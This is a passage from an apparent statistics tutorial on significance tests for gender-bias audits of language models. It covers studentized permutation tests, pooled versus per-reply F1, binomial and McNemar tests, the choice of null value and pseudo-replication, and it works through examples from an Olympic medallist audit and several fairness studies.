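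The error is usually smaller in real data. Ritzwoller and colleagues took the log earnings of about 50,000 American workers and shifted them so that men and women had the same mean. The variance was 0.531 for men and 0.392 for women. In samples of 100 people, the ordinary permutation test rejected the true hypothesis of equal means too often, while the studentized test described below rejected it at approximately the correct rate. By the variance formula, the ordinary test would have a false-positive rate of about 7% with 20 men and 80 women.

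The Olympic audit has 169 events for each gender, so unequal variances have little effect on its knowledge-based tests. The groups for the implicit-ambiguous metric are also equal in size, because each reply contributes one score to each group. The rerun that excluded confusing replies could have made the knowledge-based groups slightly unequal in size, but even with 169 events against 160, and a variance four times as large in the smaller group, the false-positive rate would be only 5.4%. The doubt about whether Biester shuffled within pairs is separate, because it concerns the correlation between the scores.

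Group sizes are more likely to differ greatly when an audit breaks its results down by sport or occupation, or when a model refuses to answer more often for one group and the auditor drops the refusals.

### Dividing by the standard error

The remedy is to studentize the statistic, which means dividing the difference by an estimate of its own standard error:

S = (mean of X − mean of Y) / √(s_X²/n_X + s_Y²/n_Y)

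Here s_X and s_Y are the standard deviations of the two groups' scores. The auditor calculates S for the real labels and for every shuffle, recalculating s_X and s_Y each time. In large samples, S has approximately a standard normal distribution under both the real and the shuffled labels, whatever the variances are, so the real value can fairly be compared with the shuffled ones.

For example, suppose 300 scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, another 100 have a standard deviation of 0.4, and the means differ by 0.07. The shuffled differences have a standard deviation of about 0.031. The observed difference is 2.3 times that, so the ordinary test gives a p-value of about 0.02. The correct standard error is 0.042, which makes S about 1.7 and the p-value about 0.09.

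The studentized test is still exact when the sharp null is true. If only the weak null is true, the test is approximately valid in large samples. In small samples the estimated standard error can be badly wrong, especially for F1 scores that cluster at 1. If a model answers 90% of women's questions perfectly, all the answers in a sample of ten will be perfect about 35% of the time. The estimated variance for women is then zero, and S overstates the evidence. Studentizing also doesn't correct for dependence between scores, such as repeated answers to one prompt.

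DiCiccio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated classifier, a model that sorts cases into positive and negative. The metric was the false-negative rate, the share of truly positive cases that the model labels negative. Each group had 200 cases, but 80% of the cases in group A were positive and only 20% in group B. The classifier was right 90% of the time in both groups, so it was fair by this metric. Over 10,000 simulations at the 0.05 level, the tests wrongly found a difference at these rates:

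| Test | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary permutation test | 0.1216 |
| Studentized permutation test | 0.0486 |
| Basic bootstrap | 0.1078 |

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling each group's data with replacement. It does not assume that the groups have the same distribution, but it is not guaranteed to be exact, and here it did little better than ordinary shuffling.

The ordinary test failed even though each group had 200 cases. The false-negative rate uses only the positive cases, and there were about 160 of these in group A and 40 in group B. Shuffling gives each group about 100, so the test underestimates how much the difference between the two rates varies by chance. The variance formula predicts a false-positive rate of about 12%, close to the simulated figure. Equal group sizes therefore keep the test valid for a difference in means, but not necessarily for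 a metric whose denominator varies between groups.

Their other comparison was with FairTest, a software package that looks for links between a protected attribute, such as age, and a model's errors. FairTest shuffles the data and uses the ordinary correlation as its statistic. In the simulation the attribute and the error were uncorrelated, but the error varied far more at low values of the attribute. At the 0.05 level, FairTest found a correlation in 75.08% of the simulations, and the studentized version in 4.28%. In this extreme setting, the standard deviation of the error was 10,000 times as large at an attribute value of 0.01 as at 1. The result shows how badly the method can fail, but F1 scores are bounded and can't vary that much, so 75% is not an estimate of the error rate in a typical bias audit.

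FairTest can also miss real dependence. In another simulation, the size of the errors depended on the attribute, but FairTest detected this in only 0.99% of runs, fewer than the 5% expected from chance alone. The studentized test detected it in 5.01%, no better than chance. A test based on correlation or a difference in means has little power when groups differ only in the spread of their scores.

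Sign-flip tests don't need studentizing in large samples. Their sharp null is that the paired differences are symmetric around zero, and their weak null is that the mean difference is zero. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that the sign-flipped average has the right variance in large samples even without symmetry.

The distinction still matters in small samples. Suppose a model's F1 is 1/3 higher on the men's event in three-quarters of pairs and 1 lower in the remaining quarter, so the mean difference is zero. In an audit of six pairs, all six will favour men about 18% of the time. The two-sided p-value is then 2/64, or about 0.03, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the model favours men on average.

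### Two ways to average F1

An auditor can average F1 over many replies in two ways. One is to calculate an F1 for each reply and take the mean, as Biester did. The other is to add up the counts from all replies and calculate a single F1 from the totals. The usual names, explained in *Statistical Topic Models for Multi-Label Document Classification* (2011), are macro-averaging and micro-averaging. The counts are true positives (TP, correct countries named), false positives (FP, wrong countries named) and false negatives (FN, medallists left out). In terms of these counts,

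F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose one reply names only the three medal-winning countries, for an F1 of 1. Another names ten countries, only one of which won a medal, for an F1 of 2/13, or about 0.15. The mean F1 is 0.58. The totals are 4 true positives, 9 false positives and 2 false negatives, so the pooled F1 is 8/19, or 0.42. The pooled F1 is lower because the long, mostly wrong reply adds more to the totals. If every reply named exactly three countries, the mean and pooled F1 would be equal.

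A mean of per-reply F1 scores can be tested like any other mean. The auditor can shuffle the scores themselves, and everything above about variances and studentizing applies. *Evaluation of Stress Detection as Time Series Events* (2025) takes this approach, applying a sign-flip test to the difference between two systems' F-scores for each person.

A pooled F1 is not an average of the individual scores, so shuffling those scores would test a different quantity. The auditor has to shuffle the replies with their counts attached, add up the new totals for each group and recalculate both F1 scores. For example, suppose an audit has these four replies:

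| Reply | Label | TP | FP | FN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Men | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Men | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | Women | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | Women | 1 | 9 | 2 |

The men's pooled F1 is 10/12 and the women's is 8/19, a difference of 0.41. If a shuffle swaps the labels of B and C, the men's group has 6 true positives and no errors, for an F1 of 1. The women's group has 3 true positives, 10 false positives and 3 false negatives, for an F1 of 6/19, so the shuffled difference is 0.68. Shuffling the four individual F1 scores would have given 0.59 for the same swap.

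For a pooled F1 on paired data, the exact method of Zmigrod and colleagues tracks four running totals, the true positives and the errors for each side. The computation grows steeply with the number of totals, but two are enough here because a swap within a pair moves counts from one side to the other without changing their sum.

Some F1 scores use both pooling and averaging. In classification tasks, "macro F1" often means the F1 calculated for each category from pooled counts and then averaged over the categories. Dwivedi and Soni's scores are averages of this kind over only four news topics. The auditor has to recalculate such a score from the shuffled predictions, as *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) does in each of 10,000 shuffles when comparing classifiers on 900 items.

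Studentizing a pooled F1 is harder because there is no simple formula for its standard error. DiCiccio and colleagues estimate it with a bootstrap. Bootstrapping every shuffle is slow, since 10,000 shuffles with 1,000 bootstrap samples each would require 10 million recalculations. In their experiments, they bootstrapped only the real data and divided each shuffled difference by the standard deviation of all the shuffled differences. This is much faster, but the test is no longer strictly exact because it treats the real arrangement differently from the shuffled ones. Anyone copying their published algorithm should also check its last step, which counts the shuffles that fall below the observed statistic, whereas the p-value is the share that equal or exceed it.

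### Why a t-test does not suit a pooled F1

A t-test compares a difference in means with its estimated standard error and takes the p-value from a standard table. *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences* (Yeh, 2000) explains why this approach fails for precision and F1 when two systems process the same texts.

The ordinary two-sample t-test assumes that the two systems' results are independent. Yeh compared two programs that find grammatical relations, such as subjects and modifiers, and measured the correlation between their successes on ten subsets of the test data. Nine of the ten correlations were between 0.29 and 0.53. Assuming independence when the correlation is 0.5 makes the standard error 41% too large, so the test misses real differences.

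A paired t-test takes the correlation into account, but it needs a value for each test item, and those values must average to the metric. Recall meets this condition because the number of relations to find is fixed and the system either finds each one or doesn't. Precision and F1 do not, because their denominators depend on how many answers the system gives. *Recommended Statistical Significance Tests for NLP Tasks* (Dror and Reichart, 2018) follows Yeh in listing only the bootstrap and permutation tests for precision and F1. A mean of per-reply F1 scores does have a value for each item, so a paired t-test on the 169 Olympic pairs would be reasonable.

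Yeh's alternative is a permutation test, which he applied to two methods of finding 103 modifier relations:

| | Method I | Method II |
|---|---|---|
| Correct relations found | 47 | 25 |
| Spurious relations found | 48 | 14 |
| Precision | 49.5% | 64.1% |
| Recall | 45.6% | 24.3% |
| F1 | 47.5% | 35.2% |

Both methods found 19 of the correct relations and 5 of the spurious ones, and shuffling leaves these alone. The other 86 relations, 34 correct and 52 spurious, came from only one method. If the methods are equivalent, each of the 86 could just as easily have come from the other, so the test assigns each one by a coin toss. When method I receives a of the correct relations and b of the spurious ones, its F1 is

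F1 = 2(19 + a) / [(19 + a) + (5 + b) + 103]

The real data have a = 28 and b = 43, which gives method I an F1 of 94/198, or 47.5%. Method II gets the rest. Yeh ran 1,048,576 shuffles, and 14,794 of them gave method I an F1 advantage at least as large as the real one. The one-sided p-value is 14,795/1,048,577, or 0.014.

Method II had better precision, and the two-sided p-value for the difference was under 0.04. On the same data, a chi-squared test, which assumes the counts being compared are independent, gave a p-value between 0.10 and 0.20. Ignoring the pairing would therefore have hidden a significant difference. Yeh notes that his test still assumes that the relations are independent of one another, which is often untrue of relations from the same text.

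### When one group's questions are harder

If one group's questions are harder, studentizing doesn't help, and neither does using the right kind of F1. This can happen when most of the men's questions are about recent Games and most of the women's are about older ones. Suppose a model's average F1 is 0.9 on recent events and 0.5 on old ones, for both men and women. An audit has 100 men's questions, 75 of them about recent events, and 100 women's questions, 25 of them about recent events. The men's average is then 0.8 and the women's is 0.6.

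If scores within each period have a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference of 0.2 is about four standard errors from zero and would be highly significant under every test in this section. That result would be correct, because the means differ, but the auditor would be wrong to attribute the difference to gender. DiCiccio and colleagues make the same point about classifiers, where a permutation test can reject because the groups have different characteristics rather than because the model treats them unfairly.

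Shuffling within each period fixes this example. Each shuffle still gives the men 75 recent questions and the women 25, so the shuffled differences centre on 0.2 instead of zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The observed 0.2 is therefore ordinary. A two-sided test has to measure distance from 0.2 rather than from zero. A simpler option is to use the average of the men's lead on recent events and their lead on old events as the test statistic, since it centres on zero under the null hypothesis.

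The choice of blocks can change whether a result is significant. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) tested whether several metrics of a model's internal workings were associated with its transfer score across 21 language models. For one metric, free shuffling gave a p-value of 0.0001, but shuffling only within families of related models gave 0.405, so the association came mostly from differences between families. Another metric remained significant under within-family shuffling (p = 0.014).

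Shuffling labels within blocks can also make a real effect easier to detect. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared maths problems that students can easily hand to an AI system with problems that they can't. Shuffling the labels across all problems gave a p-value of 0.056 for one main outcome. Shuffling only among problems of similar difficulty gave 0.027, because differences in difficulty no longer added noise to the null distribution. The choice of blocks can therefore determine whether a result falls below 0.05, so an auditor should choose them before seeing the p-values.

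For metrics such as the false-negative rate, the natural blocks are the outcome classes. DiCiccio and colleagues suggest shuffling the positive and negative cases separately. In their simulation this would keep about 160 positive cases in group A and 40 in group B, so the shuffled rates would vary as much as the real ones. The test is then exact even if the groups have different shares of positive cases. It still assumes that the positive cases in the two groups are alike. If the qualifications of one group's qualified job applicants are less obvious, the model may reject more of them, and the test will not separate that difference from bias.

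Matching items in advance is better than sorting them into blocks afterwards. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models in Iraq, writes 40% to 50% of its question templates in both Modern Standard Arabic and Iraqi Arabic, with the same meaning in each. Any systematic difference within a pair comes from the variety of Arabic, not the content of the question.

Exact matches are harder to find when the facts themselves differ. *NaijaFacts* (2026) asked models about Nigeria, the United States and the United Kingdom in five languages. Accuracy was 30 points lower for Nigeria in English but only 16 points lower in Yorùbá, where the models were often wrong about every country. To check whether online coverage explained the gap, the study compared the US and the UK. The US has a much larger online presence, but accuracy in English was almost identical, at 50.2% and 49.2%.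 The study concludes that online prominence can't explain the gap. That conclusion is too strong, because both countries are very well documented, and extra coverage may stop helping long before it reaches the British level.

An auditor also has to decide which differences to remove by matching. Suppose women's events have shorter encyclopedia articles and the model knows less about them as a result. Matching men's and women's events on article length could make the gap disappear from the test, but people who ask about women's sport would still get worse answers. Matching on length may therefore remove part of the bias the audit is meant to measure, whereas matching on the year of the event removes an accidental difference created by the auditor's choice of questions.

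## Binomial tests for counts of outputs

Biester's explicit-ambiguous metric counts replies instead of scoring them with F1. The usual test for counts is a binomial test, which calculates how unusual the number of successes would be if every trial either succeeded or failed with a stated probability of success. For this metric, a trial is a reply that lists one gender's medallists, and a success is a reply that lists the men's.

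### The exact calculation

If each of n independent trials succeeds with probability p, the probability of exactly k successes is

P(k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The fraction is the number of orders in which k successes and n − k failures can occur, and the product of the other factors is the probability of any one order. The one-sided p-value is the sum of P(k) for the observed count and every higher count.

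Suppose a model gives eight replies that list only one gender's medallists, and seven of them list the men's. If men's and women's lists were equally likely, the probability of seven men's lists would be 8/256 and the probability of eight would be 1/256. The one-sided p-value is the sum of these, 9/256, or 0.035. The two-sided p-value also counts the outcomes with one or no men's lists, so it is 18/256, or 0.070.

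When the stated probability isn't one half, the distribution is lopsided and there are two ways to get a two-sided p-value. One is to double the smaller tail. The other is to add up the probabilities of all outcomes no more likely than the observed one. If the stated probability is 1/3 and there are 5 successes in 30 trials, doubling gives 0.071 and adding up gives 0.054. An auditor should choose the method in advance and report it.

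The formula assumes that the trials are independent and share one fixed probability. The first assumption is harder to meet. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2018), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing*, point out that most language datasets contain related items, such as sentences from the same newspaper article. Thirty replies to a single prompt are an extreme case, because they show only how the model answers that prompt.

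Unequal probabilities across questions do less harm. Suppose a model always lists the men's medallists for ten fencing questions and the women's for ten gymnastics questions. The number of men's replies is then always ten, whereas the number of heads in twenty coin tosses has a standard deviation of 2.2. Differences between questions make the count less variable than a binomial count, so the test produces fewer false positives than the significance level allows.

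### The sign test and McNemar's test

Two other tests use the same calculation. The sign test compares paired scores by counting how often each side is higher. If a model's F1 differs between the men's and women's events in eight pairs, and the men's score is higher in seven of them, the two-sided p-value is again 0.070.

The sign test ignores the size of the differences, which makes it less powerful than a sign-flip test on the same scores. In the earlier example with six replies, five differences favoured men and one favoured women. The sign test gives a two-sided p-value of 14/64, or 0.22, while the sign-flip test gave 0.125 because the one negative difference was small. If every difference is +1, −1 or 0, the nonzero differences all have the same size, and the two tests give identical p-values. A sign-flip test on Biester's explicit-ambiguous scores would therefore have given the same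 results as the binomial test.

McNemar's test is for paired yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose an auditor sends a model 21 loan applications twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and gets these decisions:

| | Woman approved | Woman refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Man approved** | 1 | 1 |
| **Man refused** | 7 | 12 |

In 13 pairs the name made no difference to the decision. The other eight split seven to one in favour of the woman. If the name doesn't matter, a pair with different decisions is equally likely to favour either name. The exact McNemar test is therefore a binomial test on those eight pairs, and it gives a p-value of 0.070.

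These counts come from a medical study of 21 children. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) use them in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* to show that the exact test is too cautious. They calculated its false-positive rate at the 0.05 level in 9,595 scenarios and found an average of 2.0% and a maximum of 3.7%. They prefer the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Its false-positive rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. For the seven-to-one split, it lowers the p-value from 0.070 to 0.039.

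The mid-p test is a reasonable choice for an audit, but the 5% limit was observed in those scenarios and is not guaranteed in general. An auditor who wants a guarantee needs the exact test.

### Reconstructing GPT-4o's score

Biester reports a significant explicit-ambiguous score of 0.13 for GPT-4o, based on 86% of its replies, but not the counts behind it. The following is a reconstruction from those two figures. Of 169 questions, 86% is about 145 explicit replies. A mean score of 0.13 then means about 19 more men-only replies than women-only replies. Many splits fit this difference, and they give very different p-values:

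| Men only | Women only | Both | Mean score | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 126 | 0.13 | 0.000004 |
| 39 | 20 | 86 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 82 | 63 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The score doesn't determine the p-value because replies that list both genders count as zeros in the average but don't enter the test.

Leaving out ties is standard practice. In an example from the statistics tutorial *Operating with Data*, 50 patients take a painkiller, and 30 improve, 15 get worse and 5 don't change. The sign test discards the five and compares 30 with 15, giving a p-value of about 0.036. Counting the five as failures would give 30 successes out of 50 and a p-value of 0.20, but it would test a different hypothesis, that half of all patients improve. In the Olympic audit, the corresponding hypothesis would be that half of all explicit replies list only the men's medallists. A model could fall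 well short of half and still heavily favour men in the replies that list only one gender.

The score's significance rules out some of the splits. With an excess of 19, a two-sided test is significant at the 0.05 level only if there are at most about 83 one-gender replies. If the test was two-sided, GPT-4o must have listed both genders in at least about 60 of its 145 explicit replies. The 82 to 63 split is ruled out even if the test was one-sided.

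The same reasoning explains why Mistral Large's smaller score of 0.09 is significant. It had an excess of about 12 men-only replies out of 132, which is significant in a two-sided test only if there were at most 30 one-gender replies (a split of 21 to 9 at that maximum). Mistral Large must therefore have listed both genders about 100 times or more. Its score is low mainly because it usually listed both, not because its one-gender replies were nearly balanced. The score alone doesn't show this, so an audit should publish the counts of men-only, women-only and both-gender replies.

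### What a null value of 50% asserts

A binomial test needs a null value, the probability of success if the model is unbiased. The auditor chooses this value based on their view of what an unbiased model would do.

Biester's null value of 50% implies that neither gender's event is the natural reading of a question that doesn't mention gender. The audit includes equal numbers of men's and women's events, so a null value based on the number of events would also be 50%. A null value based on what users usually mean could be different. If 70% of the people who ask about an event without naming a gender want the men's results, a model that gives the men's results 70% of the time gives them at the rate its users want them. With enough replies, the model would still fail Biester's test, which is the right result if the concern is that women's sport is treated as secondary.

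The 50% null is harder to interpret in Su, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SPAGBias*, a test of how six models associate gender with 62 urban spaces, such as kitchens, garages and mosques. The prompt asks whether men or women are more likely to be found in the space and demands a one-word answer. The researchers collected 30 answers per space from each model and ran an exact two-sided binomial test against 50%, with a correction for the 62 tests. Even before correction, their significance level of 0.01 requires at least 23 identical answers out of 30. These are the numbers of spaces with a significant result:

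| Model | Significant spaces out of 62 |
|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59 |
| Qwen2 7B | 58 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57 |
| GPT-4 | 55 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 32 |

Su and colleagues regard the question as normative and expect a fair model to decline to answer or give balanced answers, but the prompt asks for a fact. If a model has learned that 51% of the people in a certain kind of place are women, the correct answer to "who is more likely" is "women" every time. Thirty identical answers would give a p-value of about 0.000000002, although the difference is tiny. The p-value is evidence that the model answers consistently, not that it has learned a large difference.

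A model can also answer consistently for reasons unrelated to gender. When Su and colleagues reversed the options to "women or men", the answers for neutral spaces such as bedrooms and bus stops often reversed too. The share of "men" answers from Llama 3 8B differed by an average of 0.55 between the reversed prompt and the other wordings. A model that tends to choose the first option would differ significantly from 50% in almost every space without associating any of them with a gender. Su and colleagues later pooled answers from five wordings and still found 28 to 58 significant spaces per model, but only one wording reversed the order, so a preference for the first option would not have cancelled out. An auditor can avoid this problem by using each order equally often.

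### Population shares as the null value

One alternative to 50% is the group's share in the real world. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the attributes that models assign to demographic groups with US census and national survey data. *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025) instead measures how far models' job recommendations are from a uniform distribution, which it calls perfect equality.

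The choice of null value can decide the result. In the United States, about a third of nursing home residents are men. Suppose a model writes 30 short descriptions of residents, and 7 of them describe men. The two-sided p-value is 0.005 against a null value of 50% and 0.33 against a null value of 1/3, so the count is evidence of bias only against the 50% null.

The choice of null value depends on what counts as fair. A null of 50% means that the model should treat the groups alike regardless of their real-world shares, which makes sense when the answer affects what people are offered. If the null is a population share, a model counts as unbiased when it matches the real figures. This suits a request for a realistic description, but it builds in the effects of any discrimination behind those figures. A recommender that suggested engineering jobs to women only as often as women now hold them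 would pass the test and help to keep their share unchanged.

Population shares are also hard to find. Su and colleagues found figures for only a few of their 62 spaces. One was a Chicago survey of how many men and women had ever used a salon, which is not the share of salon customers who are men. They describe these figures as illustrative, not as a benchmark, but still conclude that models amplify real differences, because the models gave men an average probability of only 2.2% in nursing homes. That is far below men's share of residents, but the conclusion assumes that the two numbers should match, and they shouldn't when the question asks which group is more likely.

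Some null values don't correspond to any standard. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) tests whether models give "balanced" answers, instead of a plain yes or no, exactly half the time. The study calls 50% a neutral reference level, but the right rate for an unbiased model depends on how many of the questions have a clear answer. A significant result therefore shows only that the rate differs from 50%, which would be expected of almost any model.

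### Testing against a noise rate

Audits that change a name and check whether the decision changes need a different kind of null value. An unbiased model should never change its decision because of a name, but models sometimes give different answers to the same request. The null value is the rate at which the decision changes when the same request is repeated.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, tested 11 models on short cases in 10 areas of decision-making, including hiring, lending and criminal sentencing. They changed the person's name or other demographic details, the prestige of a source, or the phrasing of a fact. To estimate the noise, they used 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or a single synonym, and about 5% of those decisions changed. For each model, area and kind of change, they then used a one-sided exact binomial test to check whether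 the flip rate, the share of decisions that changed, was above 5%. They corrected across all 330 tests.

Measuring the noise is better than assuming it is zero, but 300 pairs are too few to measure it precisely. If 15 of them changed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. In the same study, GPT-5.2 changed its decision in 15 of 200 name swaps (7.5%) based on real criminal records. The one-sided p-value for that result is 0.08 if the noise rate is 5%, but about 0.001 if it is 3%.

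A single noise rate also doesn't suit every model. Three models, including Claude Opus 4.6, changed their decisions in no more than 1.3% of all cases, including those where the wording or source changed, so their noise rate is probably well below 5%. A model with 1% noise could change another 3% of its decisions because of names and still be below the threshold. Basu and Chakraborty's test is too lenient to support their conclusion that protections against demographic bias are broadly effective, even though name changes altered less than 5% of decisions in every area.

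It also had very few trials, with each model seeing only ten cases per test. At least three of the ten decisions had to change for a p-value below 0.05, even before correction. The highest flip rate in the study, across all models, was 22.6%, for investment decisions when the prestige of the source changed. A model with that true rate would have had only a 40% chance of reaching three changes. Basu and Chakraborty state that 50 cases give an 80% chance of detecting a true flip rate of 10%. The exact formula gives 38%, because at least six decisions would have to change.

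Their second test shows how a null value of 50% can be a poor choice. For each case, they compared the effect of the targeted change with the average effect of 20 random word substitutions. They counted a "win" when the targeted change had the larger effect, and tested whether more than half of the cases were wins. By their formula, a case can only be a win if the decision changed, so the share of wins can never exceed the flip rate. With a flip rate of 22.6%, the test could never produce a significant result.

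Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, measured the noise separately for each of six decision models, which are built to choose between fixed options. The models made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and each request appeared in versions that differed only in the person's stated gender. When Havinga repeated all 9,450 requests to one model, Jev, 135 answers changed, a noise rate of 1.4%. The other five models, which ran locally, gave the same answers each time.

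Changing the person from a man to a woman altered between 34 and 110 of 3,150 decisions, depending on the model. The highest rate is 3.5%, so none of the six models would have failed a test against 5% noise. But most of the changes turned a no for the man into a yes for the woman, whereas noise should produce changes in both directions about equally often. McNemar's test measures this imbalance. If 110 decisions changed and 80 of them favoured women, the p-value would be below 0.00001, assuming that the pairs were independent.

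McNemar's test, by contrast, can miss changes that go in both directions, as they did in one of Havinga's models. If 20 decisions changed, 10 in each direction, the p-value would be 1 even though gender had altered all 20. The flip rate measures whether a name or gender affects decisions at all, and McNemar's test measures whether it favours one group, so an audit concerned with both questions needs both measures.

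### A balanced model that never gives both results

Suppose a model answers 140 Olympic questions, listing only the men's medallists in 70 replies and only the women's in the other 70. Its score is zero and its p-value is 1, so it passes the test. Yet it never gives a complete answer, and someone who wants the women's results gets them only half the time. A model that always lists both also has a score of zero, but it has no one-gender replies to test. The score and the p-value don't distinguish these two models.

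The null hypothesis is true in both cases, so the test isn't at fault. The auditor also has to measure how often the model lists both the men's and the women's results when the prompt doesn't specify a gender. A binomial test can compare this share with a standard, such as at least 90% of replies, but the auditor has to justify that number. Reporting the share is often enough. The auditor should also check an even split by sport, since a model that always gives the men's results for fencing and the women's results for gymnastics could produce one.

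### Too few one-gender replies

As the five-question audit showed, five one-gender replies can't produce a significant result in a two-sided test, because the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625. Asking more questions helps only if it produces more one-gender replies. A model that lists both genders in 164 of 169 replies still leaves the test with five trials. This table gives the most even split that is significant at the 0.05 level before correction:

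| One-gender replies | Most even significant split | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | – |
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 0.021 |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 0.041 |
| 30 | 21 to 9 | 0.043 |
| 100 | 61 to 39 | 0.035 |

A 5 to 0 split is significant under the mid-p version, with a p-value of 0.031. But if the null hypothesis is true and there are exactly five one-gender replies, all five agree 6.25% of the time, which is more than the auditor's intended 5%. The mid-p test's overall false-positive rate stays below 5% in Fagerland and colleagues' scenarios because the number of usable pairs varies, and the test never rejects the null hypothesis with fewer than five.

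The prompt can also cause a shortage of trials. In one version of their question, Su and colleagues added "neither" as an option and collected ten answers per space. GPT-3.5 chose "neither" more than 80% of the time, leaving fewer than two usable answers per space on average. Across seven models, 186 of the 434 combinations of model and space had no gendered answer. Forcing a choice between men and women restores the trials, and Su and colleagues argue it exposes associations that the third option hides. It also means the test measures what a model answers when it can't decline, a situation that may be rare in ordinary use.

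## Choosing the unit that is counted or shuffled

An auditor who gets too few one-gender replies can collect more by asking each question several times, but the resulting fall in the p-value is often misleading. Suppose a model answers 18 Olympic questions that don't mention gender, listing only the men's medallists in 12 replies and only the women's in 6. A two-sided binomial test gives a p-value of 0.24. If the auditor asks every question ten times and the model gives the same answer each time, the split becomes 120 to 60 and the p-value falls to about 0.00001, although the auditor has learned nothing new about how the model would answer any other question.

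The binomial test treats the 180 replies as independent coin tosses. Suppose instead that a model with no overall bias settles each of the 18 questions by one toss and then gives the same answer all 10 times. The number of men's replies then has a standard deviation of 21, while the test assumes 6.7. An 11 to 7 split among the questions becomes 110 to 70 among the replies, which is significant under the test. Splits at least that uneven occur 48% of the time, so the test would find bias in almost half of such models.

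The unit of analysis is what a test treats as one independent observation. In this example it should be the question, but the auditor used the reply. This mistake, counting dependent observations as independent ones, is called pseudo-replication. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?*, illustrate it with a researcher who wants to know whether male mice have heavier brains than female mice. Weighing the brains of one male and one female five times each gives ten numbers, as does weighing the brains of five males and five females once each, but only the second design provides evidence about a difference between the sexes.

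The mistake is common. Lazic and colleagues examined 200 animal studies in which researchers treated the parents and measured the offspring, so the parent (or its litter) was the correct unit. They found pseudo-replication in 46% of the studies and a correct analysis in 22%. The rest gave too little information to tell.

### What a repeated reply adds

Most models vary their replies at ordinary settings, so ten replies to one question give more information than one. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that these replies may be independent draws from the model's output for that prompt, but that treating them like answers from different people makes confidence intervals too narrow.

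Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how much the repeats are worth. With n questions and K replies to each, the variance of the average score is

(B + W/K) / n

B is the variance of the model's expected score across questions, and W is the average variance among replies to the same question. Repeating the questions reduces only the part that comes from W.

In Miller's example, scores are 0 or 1 and each question has its own success probability, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between questions, B, is then 1/12, and the average variance within a question, W, is 1/6. With 18 questions asked once, the variance of the mean score is 0.0139. Asking each question ten times lowers it to 0.0056, but asking 180 different questions once lowers it to 0.0014 with the same number of requests. Repeating the 18 questions can never reduce the variance by more than two-thirds.

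Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always gives its most probable answer, doesn't help either. Replies to the same question no longer vary, but each question's expected score becomes 0 or 1. In Miller's example this triples B to 1/4, so the total variance is the same as with one ordinary reply per question.

A simple remedy is to reduce each question to one number. Suppose a model answers six questions ten times each, and the counts of replies favouring men are 10, 9, 9, 8, 6 and 3. A binomial test on all 60 replies, 45 of which favour men, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0001. Subtracting the 5 expected under an even split from each count leaves +5, +4, +4, +3, +1 and −2, which add up to 15. The auditor can run a sign-flip test on these six numbers, with the null hypothesis that each question is as likely to lean a given amount towards women as towards men. Three of the 64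 sign patterns give a sum of 15 or more, so the two-sided p-value is 6/64, or 0.094.

### Shuffling whole names

A permutation test goes wrong in the same way when the auditor shuffles single answers but the group label applies to a larger unit. Lazic and colleagues summarise how to find the correct unit as "sample size is where you randomise". In an audit of names, the label "man" or "woman" applies to the name, so all the scores for one name must move together in every shuffle.

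Suppose an auditor puts each of eight names on 50 different CVs and asks a model to rate the candidates from 1 to 10. The ratings for each name have a standard deviation of 1, and their averages are:

| Men's names | Average rating | Women's names | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| James | 7.2 | Anna | 6.8 |
| Robert | 6.9 | Helen | 6.3 |
| Peter | 6.4 | Laura | 6.0 |
| Simon | 6.1 | Ruth | 5.9 |

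The men's average is 6.65 and the women's is 6.25, a difference of 0.4. If the auditor shuffles the 400 individual ratings, the shuffled differences have a standard deviation of about 0.11, and the p-value is about 0.0002. If the auditor instead shuffles whole names, keeping each name's ratings together, there are 70 ways to divide the eight names into two groups of four. Of these, 16 give a difference of at least 0.4 in either direction, so the p-value is 0.23.

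The ratings differ a lot from name to name within each gender, and Anna's average is higher than Peter's and Simon's. Shuffling single ratings spreads each name's 50 ratings across both groups, so the differences between names almost cancel out in the shuffled data, but not in the real data, where each group has only four names. If names varied this much and gender had no effect, shuffling single ratings would still give a significant result at the 0.05 level about half the time.

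Averaging each name's ratings and shuffling the eight averages is equivalent to shuffling whole names if every name has the same number of ratings. The two can differ if the model refuses to rate some candidates, because the average of the averages gives every name equal weight, while the average of all ratings gives more weight to names with fewer refusals.

The same rule applies to groups of related items. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) trained a classifier to read, from a language model's internal states, how a piece of evidence bears on a causal question. The study built the null distribution by drawing one random relabelling for each scenario and applying it to every item in that scenario.

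The Olympic audit collected one reply per question, but its questions are related. Many events recur at successive Games, and a model that takes "coxed eights" to mean the men's race in 2012 probably does the same for 2016. Biester's sport averages, which favoured men in fencing and women in artistic gymnastics, suggest that replies within a sport tend to lean the same way. To test whether the bias would extend to other sports, an auditor could flip the signs of all the scores in a sport together.

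### Labels that vary within a prompt

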